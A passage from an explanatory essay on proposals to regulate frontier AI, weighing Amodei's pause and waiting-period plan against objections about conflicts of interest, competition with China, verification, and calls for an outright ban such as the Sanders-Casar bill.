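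Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, favours regulation but objects to letting Amodei design it, since Anthropic is currently winning the race. This conflict of interest doesn't disprove the danger, but it is a good reason for Congress to write the thresholds and give the power to someone outside the industry. Brivael Le Pogam, a startup founder, asks who would then control the regulator. Written grounds, time limits and appeals would reduce the risk of abuse, although a hostile administration could still do a lot of damage within those limits.

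The argument about China is harder to answer, because an American law wouldn't make Chinese developers wait. Amodei himself rejects a full pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. In his November essay, he estimated that the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. A developer can stay ahead if it pauses for less time than its lead and nobody steals the model in the meantime.

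The waiting period would delay research by less than its full length, because researchers could keep using older models. If a new model would double the speed of research, the work done during a 90-day wait would have taken 45 days with the new model, so the wait sets researchers back 45 days. With two such models a year, they lose 90 days a year, and a six-month lead lasts about two years. If new models made research ten times faster, each wait would set them back 81 days and the lead would last little more than a year, yet this is when people would most need the time to study a new model.

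Amodei would combine the pause with controls on chip exports and limits on China's remote use of data centres. Zvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests and that the United States has other ways to restrain China. The American and Chinese governments have agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents, but it wouldn't let either side verify that the other has stopped a training run. Without a way to verify this, neither could safely rely on the other's promise to pause if both do.

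### The case for a ban

Some critics think the November principles would allow far too much. Andrew Yoon, of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI, says that the proposed waits are too short and that nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from speeding up dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, argue that approving models one by one can't work because nobody can reliably tell which models will become dangerous, so official approval might only make a dangerous model look safe.

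In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. Sanders has proposed 20-year prison terms for people who build such systems, according to Tom's Hardware.

A ban's greatest advantage is probably that regulators would no longer have to predict how a superintelligent model would behave. They would still need a way to tell, before training finished, whether a model was close to the banned level of capability. A national ban would also leave foreign developers free to continue. If Yoon, Westover and Sheffield are right about the danger, it is a reason to seek an international ban rather than to approve American models one at a time.

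Zvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant developer, including those in China, joined it. If he would, the remaining problem is verification, which governments could start working on. If not, better promises between rivals won't be enough to make Anthropic stop.
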